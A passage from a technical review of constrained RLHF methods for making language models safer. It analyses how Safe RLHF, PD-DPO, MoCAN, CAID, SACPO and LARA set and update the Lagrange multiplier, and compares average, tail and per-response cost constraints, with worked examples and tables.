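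The proof also treats the network's policies as a convex set. Li and colleagues assume only that the set of allowed weights is convex, which does not guarantee that the policies are. The earlier model that chooses two tokens independently has a convex set of parameters, but it cannot represent an equal mixture of *aa* and *bb*. The proof needs this step only to extend the result from distributions to neural networks.

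Li and colleagues illustrate the method with one prompt and two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0. The constraint allows the response with reward 1 at most 30% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the ordinary method keeps oscillating, while the optimistic one converges.

A linear approximation near the optimum explains why. The table shows how much the distance from the optimum changes per step for the ordinary method and three modifications, all with a policy step of 0.6.

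| Multiplier update | Multiplier step | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the cost of the old policy | 0.6 | +2.2% |
| Uses the cost of the old policy | 0.2 | −0.2% |
| Uses the cost of the newly updated policy | 0.6 | −1.5% |
| Optimistic, with an ordinary policy update | 0.6 | −1.3% |

Optimism is therefore one of several ways to stabilize this example. A smaller multiplier step also works, though slowly, and so does measuring the cost after the policy update instead of before it. In the Safe RLHF equations, the multiplier step uses the old policy's cost.

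Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They made only the multiplier update optimistic and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. The optimistic method met the constraint and had higher reward and safety scores than the standard method.

The experiment used settings chosen to make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about 5 times that of Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size of 0.5 was 12.5 times the value Safe RLHF used in its last two rounds. The experiment therefore shows that optimism helps when steps are too large, but not that Safe RLHF was unstable at its own settings or that optimism would have improved it.

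### Why a small multiplier reacts late

Dai and colleagues update $\ln\lambda$ in steps proportional to $\lambda$, so a small multiplier changes slowly. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a violation of 2 points, $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.08 when $\lambda=1$, but only by 0.004 when $\lambda=0.05$.

If a model satisfies the constraint for a while and then starts to violate it, the multiplier will have decayed and will recover slowly. For example, the violation could stay at 2 points while the multiplier rises from 0.05 to 1.

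| Update rule | Steps from 0.05 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Add $\alpha$ times the violation to $\lambda$ | 12 |
| Add $\alpha$ times the violation to $\ln\lambda$ | 38 |
| Safe RLHF: add $\alpha\lambda$ times the violation to $\ln\lambda$ | About 240 |

For most of those 240 steps, the multiplier puts almost no pressure on the policy to become safer. The decay slows in the same way, so with 2 points of slack, a multiplier at 1 also takes about 240 steps to fall to 0.05. The problem is therefore most likely in long runs, or when the limit is easy to meet at first.

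Above 1, the same factor speeds up the multiplier's growth. If a violation of 2 points persists, the multiplier rises from 1 to about 4 in 10 steps and to 62 in 14. The violation would normally shrink before then, but the multiplier could keep accelerating if the policy learns slowly or cannot meet the limit. This may be partly why Ji and colleagues needed a ceiling on the multiplier in Safe RLHF-V.

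A developer can reduce both problems by dropping the extra factor of $\lambda$. The multiplier then changes by the same percentage for a given violation, whatever its current size. A small positive floor on the multiplier would also limit recovery time. Neither change would alter the target solution, provided the optimal multiplier is above the floor.

### How splitting the KL penalty changes the problem

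Because Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty, its effective KL coefficient is $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. For a fixed multiplier, the best response distribution is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

The weights on reward and cost, $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, sum to 1, so the distribution approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-2c/\beta}$ as $\lambda$ grows. With the ordinary Lagrangian, it would concentrate on the responses with the lowest cost. Safe RLHF therefore cannot reduce the average cost below some minimum, whatever the multiplier. If the cost limit is lower than this minimum, the multiplier rises forever. This can happen even when Slater's condition holds.

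At $\beta=0.1$, the value Dai and colleagues used, the minimum is unlikely to matter. Lowering a response's cost by one point multiplies its weight by up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the reference model refuses once in a million tries, and a refusal costs one point less than the alternatives, a large multiplier can make refusals almost certain. At $\beta=1$, the factor is at most 7.4, so the model would refuse no more than about 7 times in a million. The minimum matters when $\beta$ is large and either safe responses are rare or the cost model scores them only slightly lower than unsafe ones.

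The changing coefficient also affects multipliers of ordinary size. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two possible responses. The safe response has cost −1 and reward 0 for both prompts. The harmful response has cost 1 for both, with reward 2 for one prompt and 4 for the other. The reference model gives each response with probability 1/2, $\beta=1$, and the limit on average cost is 0.

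Both forms of the penalty meet the limit exactly at $\lambda=1.5$, but they reach different policies. The ordinary Lagrangian gives the harmful responses 27% and 73% of the time, while the split penalty, with an effective coefficient of 1.25, gives them 31% and 69% of the time. If the two rewards were 18 and 20 instead, both forms would meet the limit at $\lambda=9.5$, and the split penalty's effective coefficient would be 5.25. The ordinary Lagrangian's result would not change, but the split penalty would give 45% and 55%, close to the reference model.

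The split penalty does correspond to a well-defined constrained problem. Rearranging the terms gives the Lagrangian for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]+\frac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le b.$$

This problem is convex over response distributions, so the duality results still apply. But the multiplier step in Safe RLHF omits the KL term, so it enforces a different constraint. Adding $\beta/2$ times the measured KL divergence to the average cost would make the policy and multiplier steps consistent, although the limit would then apply to KL divergence as well as harmfulness.

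The mismatch can even reverse the effect of the multiplier. In the ordinary problem, raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost. With the split penalty, the expected cost changes at a rate proportional to

$$-\big(\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Cov}(c,r)\big),$$

where the variance and covariance compare responses to the same prompt and then average over prompts. If the reward model penalizes unsafe responses more strongly than the cost model does, the covariance can be negative enough to make this rate positive. For example, with $r=-3c$, raising $\lambda$ moves weight from a strong safety signal to a weaker one. A violation then raises the multiplier, which makes the violation worse. This should be rare when annotators judge helpfulness separately from harmlessness, but a developer can check the covariance before training.

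The loss on ordinary text has a similar side effect. Dai and colleagues do not divide it by $1+\lambda$, so its weight relative to the reward also grows with the multiplier. In the first round, this relative weight was 16 at $\lambda=1$ and would have been 40 at $\lambda=4$. The larger weight pulls the model further towards its instruction-following examples when the constraint is tight.

### Lag and feedback control

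An ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the policy meets the limit. By then it may be too high, and it starts to fall only once the policy is safer than the limit requires. It can then fall too far, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy violates its constraints when the multiplier reacts too slowly.

Averaging the measured costs adds more delay. Safe RLHF uses a moving average because the cost of one batch is noisy. The adaptive version of PD-DPO averages over a window of 128 scores. At the reported batch size of 16, the window covers 8 of the run's 20 steps.

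Delay reduces the largest stable step size for the multiplier. In Li and colleagues' two-response example, that limit is about 0.24 when the cost comes from the old policy, and roughly 0.03 when it comes from a moving average that lags by about ten steps. Averaging removes noise, but the developer then has to take smaller multiplier steps.

Engineers deal with the same problem in thermostats and cruise control. A common solution is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. If $e_t$ is the current violation, the multiplier becomes

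$$\lambda_t=\Big[K_P\,e_t+K_I\sum_{s\le t}e_s+K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\Big]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The integral term is the ordinary multiplier update. The proportional term responds to the current violation at once and disappears as soon as the violation does. The derivative term responds to changes, so it can lower the multiplier while the cost is still above the limit but falling quickly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced this method in 2020 to reduce oscillation and overshoot.

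The proportional term acts much like a stronger KL penalty. Near the optimum, the damping is proportional to $\beta+K_P\,\mathrm{Var}(c)$. In the two-response example, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the variance is 0.21, so $K_P=0.6$ would more than triple the damping. Unlike a larger $\beta$, the proportional term would not move the optimum, because it is zero when the policy exactly meets the limit.

An optimistic multiplier acts as a controller with integral and proportional terms of equal weight, as long as it stays above zero. This is because adding up $g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})$ over a run gives the sum of past violations plus the current one, apart from a constant. This helps explain why the optimistic update in the Alpaca-7B experiment could be useful even though the policy update was ordinary.

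*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the unknown influences on the cost during training and compensates for them. The method includes ordinary and PID multipliers as special cases, and it reduced oscillation in simulated control tasks.

Oscillation gets worse when a network produces a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a network can wrongly penalize safe states because they resemble dangerous ones nearby. Its solution adds immediate feedback from the current constraint violation. A language model with a separate multiplier for each prompt could have the same problem.

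Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider setting the multiplier to its best value for the current policy. The Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so this value is zero when the policy is under the limit and jumps to the maximum when it is over. Neither regularizing the policy's entropy nor adding RLHF's KL penalty prevents the jump, because the Lagrangian remains linear in $\lambda$. Their alternative makes the objective nonlinear in $\lambda$ and finds the best value with a short search. It met the limit on average cost in all six of their test settings.

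These results support using feedback control, but the right controller settings may not transfer to language models. A robot simulator can run many episodes with little compute and often provides the constraint cost directly. In RLHF, each measurement requires a large model to write responses and another to score them, which leaves fewer updates for tuning the controller.

### Measured multipliers in language models

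Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier and the average cost for the first round of Safe RLHF, and report that the multiplier is smaller when the model satisfies the constraint. In the image-and-text version, the multiplier moved less smoothly, as described earlier. In the adaptive version of PD-DPO, the multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and fell once the cost was under it. These curves show that the multiplier responds in the right direction. Measuring how much the final model depends on chance would require several runs with different random seeds.

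PD-DPO provides some indirect evidence about this. The adaptive run started from a model trained at $\lambda=2$ and took less than an hour. The PD-DPO ablation study varied only the limit on average cost and scored the resulting models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts.

| Limit in training | Average cost on test prompts | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
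| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

The scores move in the expected direction, but raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average reward by 5.7 points. If both runs had converged, the optimal objective would have changed by roughly the multiplier times 0.005, or about 0.05 even at the multiplier's cap of 10. The comparison is rough because the objective includes the KL penalty and the cost model for testing differs from the one for training. Still, such a large jump suggests that the 20-step runs stopped before they converged, or that they vary a lot by chance.

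*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* tuned the limit to 1.495 to get what it describes as a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A constraint is supposed to let developers choose an acceptable level of harm and leave the weight to the algorithm, but here the limit became another weight to adjust.

The same paper reports that adapting the multiplier clearly improved on the model with a fixed multiplier of 2. This is hard to reconcile with its ablation tables, where a fixed multiplier of 3 gave an average cost of −10.60 and an average reward of 0.14. Both are better than the adaptive run achieved with the chosen limit of 1.495 on the same test set and with the same scoring models.

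## Solving for the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF updates the multiplier while the model is still training, so each update relies on the costs of a half-trained model. Huang and colleagues instead find the multiplier first, which is possible because the dual function can be estimated without any training, and then train the model once with that multiplier fixed.

### From sampled responses to a multiplier

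Huang and colleagues require the trained model's average safety score, which is the cost with its sign flipped, to exceed the reference model's by at least a margin $m$. Equivalently, the trained model's average cost must be at most the reference model's average cost minus $m$. As before, let $c$ be the cost minus this limit.

Their method for developers who already have reward and cost models is called MoCAN. It has five steps:

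1. Sample $K$ responses from the reference model for each of $N$ prompts.
2. Score every response with both models, which gives $r_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ for response $j$ to prompt $i$.
3. Estimate the dual function by

$$\hat d(\lambda)=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{(r_{ij}-\lambda c_{ij})/\beta}\Big).$$

4. Minimize $\hat d$ over $\lambda\ge0$ by gradient descent.
5. Train the model once on the combined score $r-\lambda c$.

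The slope of the estimate is

$$\hat d'(\lambda)=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_{ij}(\lambda)\,c_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}(\lambda)=\frac{e^{(r_{ij}-\lambda c_{ij})/\beta}}{\sum_{k}e^{(r_{ik}-\lambda c_{ik})/\beta}}.$$

The weights favour responses with a high combined score, so the double sum predicts the average cost of a model trained at $\lambda$. Gradient descent adjusts the multiplier on the same principle as Safe RLHF, but each step only reweights stored numbers, whereas Constrained DPO has to train a model to compute each gradient. Huang and colleagues add that Constrained DPO's update can make the multiplier negative, in which case the method no longer solves the constrained problem.

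The experiments used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each and two scores per response, so the search ran on 256,000 stored scores. A developer who changes the margin or $\beta$ can reuse these scores.

MoCAN trains with DPO instead of PPO. For each pair of responses, it samples a winner from the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the combined score. DPO then trains on these artificial preferences. With enough pairs and a network that can represent every policy, the result is the Gibbs policy for the chosen multiplier.

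Gradient descent finds the multiplier quickly if the dual function is neither too sharply curved nor too flat. The curvature is the variance of the safety score across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. If the scores are bounded, the dual function is smooth, meaning its curvature has an upper limit. Huang and colleagues give this limit as $G/\beta$, where $G$ is the largest absolute safety score, but the variance can reach $G^2$, so the limit should be $G^2/\beta$. With $G=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 4,000 instead of 200.

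Local strong convexity means that the dual function's curvature stays above some positive number near the optimal multiplier. With one constraint, this requires that at least some prompts have responses that differ in cost. Close to the optimum, each step of gradient descent then shrinks the error by a constant factor. The error shrank this way in a 40-step test on the sampled scores. The theorem assumes that the developer can evaluate the dual function exactly.

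### Working from preference data

PeCAN is the version for developers who have human comparisons but no scoring models. It first trains two language models with DPO, one on the helpfulness comparisons and one on the safety comparisons. It uses the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{help}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and the corresponding ratio for the safety model as the safety score. PeCAN estimates the multiplier from these scores and trains a third model on artificial preferences, as MoCAN does.

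Each log-ratio equals the score it replaces plus an unknown offset that depends only on the prompt. The offset would make an absolute limit on cost meaningless, but it cancels out of a margin, which compares two models on the same prompts. PeCAN therefore doesn't need safe/unsafe labels to set a zero point.

In tests with GPT-4 as the judge, PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to calibration, since the log-ratios predicted human choices less reliably than the scoring models did. They did not test whether PeCAN's models met their margins.

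### Predicted and measured safety

The main experiment trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF, at $\beta=0.1$. The table shows the safety improvement MoCAN predicted before training and the 95% interval for the improvement measured afterwards.

| Multiplier | Predicted improvement | Measured interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
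| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. This is good evidence that a multiplier chosen in distribution space can work for a real network. It tests the constraint more directly than Safe RLHF's human evaluation did, because the cost model that defines the constraint also measures the result. (Whether its scores track harm is a separate question.)

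MoCAN has a convergence theorem for the multiplier, which Safe RLHF lacks, and Zhang and colleagues' one-shot theorem bounds the constraint error of the model trained with that multiplier. Both results rely on the exact dual function. The second also requires a small parametrization gap and needs training to find the best policy the network can represent. MoCAN never measures the trained model's cost, so it cannot correct a model that violates the constraint.

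MoCAN took about 15 hours to align one model on a single 48 GB graphics card, while a round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours on eight cards. Some of the difference comes from training only a small adapter and using DPO instead of PPO, rather than from dualization.

### Rare responses in the estimate

The dual function averages an exponential over reference responses, and at low $\beta$ a single response can dominate that average. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a combined score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. A sample of 128 responses has an 88% chance of missing the rare one.

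| $\beta$ | Share of the rare response in the Gibbs policy | True dual value | Estimate if the sample misses it | Estimate if it appears once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.002 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.008 | 0 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.314 | 0 | 0.515 |

At $\beta=1$, whether the sample includes the rare response has little effect on the estimate. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives this response almost every time, but the sample probably won't contain it. The estimate is therefore either far too low or far too high, and it averages about 0.06, a fifth of the true value. Because the logarithm is concave, this kind of estimate is too low on average for any $\beta$.

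The same problem affects the multiplier. Suppose every prompt has a harmful response with reward 1 and cost 1, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1. The reference model refuses once in 1,000 tries, $\beta=0.1$, and the limit on average cost is 0. The optimal policy refuses half the time, and the optimal multiplier is 0.845. The table shows the multiplier a developer with many prompts would estimate, and how often a model trained exactly at that multiplier would refuse.

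| Responses per prompt | Prompts with a sampled refusal | Estimated multiplier | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12% | No finite value | n/a |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.897 | 74% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.848 | 51% |

With 128 responses per prompt, most prompts have no sampled refusal to reweight. Even a very large multiplier gives an estimated average cost of 0.76, so the limit looks unreachable and the search never converges. Adding prompts would not help, because 88% of them would still lack a refusal. Increasing $\beta$ would not help either, because the limit requires refusals half the time whatever $\beta$ is, so the optimal multiplier rises to 3.95 at $\beta=1$.

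Huang and colleagues saw milder versions of both effects. Their estimated multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. The multiplier is harder to estimate for strict margins because the predicted improvement levels off as the multiplier grows. An error of 0.1 in the predicted improvement shifts the estimated multiplier by about 0.02 between multipliers of 0.75 and 0.90, but by about 0.09 between 1.25 and 2.00.

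*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves a bound on the error in the estimated multiplier. It assumes that rewards and costs have absolute values of at most $R$ and $C$, that the search stays between 0 and $\Lambda$, and that the dual function's curvature is at least $\mu$ throughout this range. The largest part of the error from sampling $K$ responses per prompt is then

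$$\frac{C}{2\mu\sqrt K}\,e^{4(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}.$$

If $R$, $C$, $\Lambda$ and $\mu$ are all 1, the bound requires about 240 million responses per prompt at $\beta=1$, and about $10^{71}$ at $\beta=0.1$, to keep the total error from sampling responses below 0.1. The bound covers the worst case, and real samples do much better, as MoCAN's predictions show. But a developer cannot use it to decide whether 128 responses are enough. A more useful check is to repeat the estimate with half the responses and see whether the multiplier changes.

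### Correcting the multiplier after training

CAID, the iterative method of Zhang and colleagues, adds the feedback that MoCAN lacks. It starts from the multiplier that dualization provides and trains the model. It then samples responses from the trained model, measures their average safety improvement, and updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda-\eta\,(\text{measured improvement}-m)\big]_+.$$

Training resumes with the new multiplier, and the cycle repeats. The measured improvement is a plain average with no exponential in it, so a response that was rare before training but that the model now gives often will show up in the sample.

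Zhang and colleagues compared CAID with the one-shot method on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, using Alpaca-7B and the same scoring models as MoCAN. Each multiplier update used 600 prompts with 64 responses per prompt. CAID ran for four rounds of one training epoch each, and the one-shot method trained for four epochs at a fixed multiplier.

| Required safety improvement | Safety, one-shot | Safety, CAID | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, CAID |
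|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The one-shot method fell short at every threshold from 3 to 7 and overshot at 8 and 9. CAID met six of the seven thresholds and differed from the target by 0.74 points on average, compared with 1.52 for the one-shot method. It was further from the target than the one-shot method only at 9, where it overshot by 2.4 points. CAID's results for thresholds 3 and 4 are identical, including the confidence intervals, so they probably come from the same model.

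At every threshold, CAID also improved helpfulness more than the one-shot method did, and GPT-4o-mini rated its responses to 100 harmful prompts from the adversarial benchmark AdvBench as safer.

But part of the difference must come from something in the training procedure other than a better multiplier. For the threshold of 9, CAID started from the one-shot multiplier of 0.823 and used a step size of 0.0005, so the multiplier barely moved. Yet the measured safety improvement rose from 5.38 after the first round to 11.30 after the second. The final model beat the one-shot model by about 1.8 points on safety and 2.6 on helpfulness, after the same number of epochs at almost the same multiplier. Possible causes include CAID's use of a small validation set to select a model, and the fact that it restarts the learning-rate schedule and draws new artificial preferences each round.

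The two sets of experiments also give different results for the multiplier. Near a multiplier of 0.82, Huang and colleagues predict an improvement of about 3 points, while Zhang and colleagues predict 9. Both used the same reference model, cost model, dataset and $\beta$, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. A developer should therefore estimate the multiplier in their own setup instead of copying a published value.

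CAID's theory improves on Safe RLHF's by allowing for noisy measurements and imperfect training. It gives a bound similar to the earlier one for dual descent. In an unlimited run, the best dual value is at most $\eta S^2/2+\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ above the network's minimum, where $S^2$ bounds the average squared size of the measured slopes and $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the training error allowed in each round. That error may be large after one epoch of DPO. The accompanying bound on constraint error also describes the network's exact best policy at the best multiplier, rather than the model that training produced.

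With the extra rounds, aligning a model took about 5.5 hours, 170 minutes more than the one-shot method, using five graphics cards for training and three for generating and scoring responses.

### Training for helpfulness, then safety

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, split the training itself into two stages. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that an exponential of a sum is a product:

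$$\pi_\lambda\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\ =\ \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}.$$

The factor in brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone, up to normalization. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and use the result as the reference model for safety training, with a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=2$, the coefficient in the safety stage is 0.05. In distribution space, this gives the same policy as training on both scores at once, and the order of the stages does not matter. The factorization depends on the KL penalty, whereas the approach of Huang and colleagues extends to other divergences.

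Splitting the stages lets each one use its own data and algorithm. Besides DPO, Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses labelled good or bad. KTO worked well for the helpfulness stage, but using it for safety after DPO gave much worse results than using DPO for both. Reversing the order of the stages usually gave similar models, but the models differed noticeably when safety came first and the helpfulness stage used a KL coefficient of 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest that limits of the network or errors in DPO training could explain this difference.

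For SACPO, Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$ rather than solving for the multiplier, because they considered updating it during training too slow and unstable. Like SACPO, PD-DPO starts with helpfulness. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* presents not needing to know the optimal multiplier beforehand as an advantage of PD-DPO.

A variant called P-SACPO makes the search cheaper. It trains a second model with a deliberately large multiplier $\bar\lambda$, then averages its weights with those of the helpfulness model. There is a good reason to expect this to work. If $\pi_0$ is the helpfulness policy, the Gibbs policies satisfy

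$$\pi_{q\bar\lambda}\ \propto\ \pi_0^{\,1-q}\,\pi_{\bar\lambda}^{\,q},$$

so averaging the log-probabilities of complete responses with weight $q$ on the safer model gives exactly the policy for the multiplier $q\bar\lambda$. Averaging network weights has the same effect only insofar as log-probabilities change linearly with the weights. A developer would still have to measure the merged model's cost to know which multiplier it corresponds to.

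With GPT-4 as the judge, SACPO models trained for helpfulness and then for safety with DPO beat the Safe RLHF models on both criteria. Wachi and colleagues tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 red-teaming prompts, because judges tended to rate safe answers to dangerous questions as helpful too. The experiments compared win rates without setting a limit on average cost, so they do not test whether the models satisfy a constraint.

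SACPO comes with a bound on constraint violation, which Safe RLHF lacks. It assumes that the true scores are linear in a known set of features and that the final policy meets the limit according to the estimated safety score. The bound is then roughly the error in the safety score multiplied by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{\beta}\big(\text{score errors}+|\lambda^\star-\hat\lambda|\,B\big)\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the multiplier used and $B$ is the largest size a score can have. With $\beta=0.1$ and $B=5$, a multiplier that is off by 0.1 makes this factor about 22,000, even before any score errors. The guarantee is therefore useful only with a very accurate multiplier, which SACPO leaves the developer to find.

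### Choosing responses from a frozen model

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, skips training. It estimates the multiplier from reference responses, as MoCAN does, and uses $r-\lambda c$ to choose among responses at inference time. The simplest version is best-of-$N$, which samples $N$ responses to each query and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

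No network has to learn the Gibbs policy, so the parametrization gap and the errors from training disappear. But every query requires generating $N$ responses and scoring each with both models. The experiments used $N=20$.

According to the paper, the calibrated multiplier solves the expected-cost problem for methods that choose among complete responses, including best-of-$N$. But best-of-$N$ does not sample from the Gibbs policy. In the earlier example with two responses and $\beta=1$, the optimal multiplier is 1, where the harmful response A and the safe response B have equal combined scores. With a multiplier just below 1, best-of-20 returns A if any of the 20 samples is A, which is almost always the case. Just above 1, it almost always returns B, so the average cost jumps from 1 to −1, as if there were no KL penalty.

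The decoder could fix this by choosing among its $N$ responses at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, the same weights used to estimate the multiplier. If the decoder draws as many responses as were used in calibration, the estimated cost is an unbiased prediction of its actual cost, even with only 20 responses per prompt. If the prompts also come from the same distribution as in calibration, the multiplier would be right for this decoder, although too large for the true Gibbs policy.

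The researchers calibrated LARA on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To guard against a mismatch with later prompts, they recalculated the multiplier on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile. The whole calculation took about two minutes. The table shows their results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
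| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | n/a |

Best-of-20 met every feasible limit, usually with about 0.13 points to spare. The multiplier rises steeply as the limit approaches the lowest cost the sampled responses allow. The paper describes a limit of −5 as infeasible for the base model, but the calibration shows only that 20 responses per prompt are too few to reach it. A larger sample might contain safer responses.

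Some decoding methods apply the combined score to each token instead of to complete responses. For these methods, the paper presents the multiplier as a heuristic because they only approximate the Gibbs policy's next-token probabilities. In tests on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, all the token-level methods made Llama less helpful, according to the Beaver scoring models. Best-of-20 did much better, and was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall.

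With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ratings of best-of-20 responses differed little whether the multiplier was zero, the calibrated value or much larger. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but it is also unclear whether users would notice any difference from the calibrated multiplier.

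## Average, per-prompt and per-response constraints

Safe RLHF limits average cost as a proxy for a stricter goal, that no response the model can produce has a positive cost. Dai and colleagues intend the adjustable limit to control the probability of a harmful response, but average cost does not determine that probability. The CMDP theorems on duality and convergence apply only to the constraint on average cost.

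One can also write the strict version as an average constraint by setting negative costs to zero and requiring $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]\le 0$. This expectation is never negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with strict inequality. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the theorems that assume it do not apply.

The limit on average cost is still the norm. Liu and colleagues call it the standard constrained RLHF objective in their 2026 paper on general utility.

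### Which constraint implies which

A developer can also choose something between a limit on the average and a limit on every response.

| Constraint | Condition | What else it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | $\mathbb{E}[c]\le b$ | None of the others |
| Per-prompt | $\mathbb{E}[c\mid x]\le b$ for every prompt $x$ | Expected |
| Probability | $\Pr(c>b)\le\delta$ | None of the others |
| Tail | The worst share $\alpha$ of costs averages at most $b$ | Expected, and $\Pr(c>b)<\alpha$ |
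| Per-response | $c(x,y)\le b$ for every possible response | All the others |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the most harmful fraction $\alpha$ of responses, such as the worst tenth when $\alpha=0.1$. This is at least as high as the average over all responses, so capping CVaR at $b$ also caps the expected cost at $b$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the cap also ensures that fewer than a tenth of responses exceed $b$, because if a tenth did, the average of the worst tenth would exceed $b$ too.

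The other implications fail in simple cases. In the earlier example with one prompt and two responses, a model that gives the harmful response half the time meets both the expected and the per-prompt limit of 0. A tail constraint can miss a rare prompt. If 1% of prompts always get a response with cost 5 and the rest get responses with cost −10, the worst tenth of responses has an average cost of −8.5, which is within the limit. Limiting the share of unsafe responses does not limit the average cost either. If 5% of responses have cost 20 and the rest have costs just below 0, few responses are unsafe, but the average cost is about 1.

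Duality theory covers more of the constraints in this table than the Safe RLHF formulation suggests. The probability of an unsafe response is an expected cost in which responses over the limit cost 1 and all others cost 0. The zero-gap result therefore applies if some policy gets this probability below $\delta$. But a response slightly over the limit then counts the same as an extremely harmful one, so making a response less harmful doesn't help satisfy the constraint unless it brings the response within the limit.

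The per-response constraint is the hardest to train for. A softmax network gives every response some probability, so it cannot meet the constraint exactly if even one unsafe response exists. A developer can meet it with a filter, by training a model for helpfulness alone and drawing responses to each prompt until one has a cost of at most 0. If the model has reached its Gibbs policy, this procedure samples from the best policy that never gives a response that is unsafe according to the cost model. In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, the helpful model gives the harmful answer 88% of the time, so the filter needs about eight draws per prompt. For prompts where safe responses are extremely rare, the developer would need a standard refusal to fall back on.

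### How much harm an average allows

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones. In their example, a model answers two prompts with responses that cost −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0, although one of its two responses is unsafe. (Their own method, RePO, penalizes only positive costs.)

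A stricter limit reduces this problem, but less than one might expect. Suppose costs lie between −20 and 20 and the average must be at most −3, the limit in the last two rounds of Safe RLHF. If a share $p$ of responses each cost $u$ and all the others cost −20, the average is $pu-20(1-p)$. The limit therefore allows

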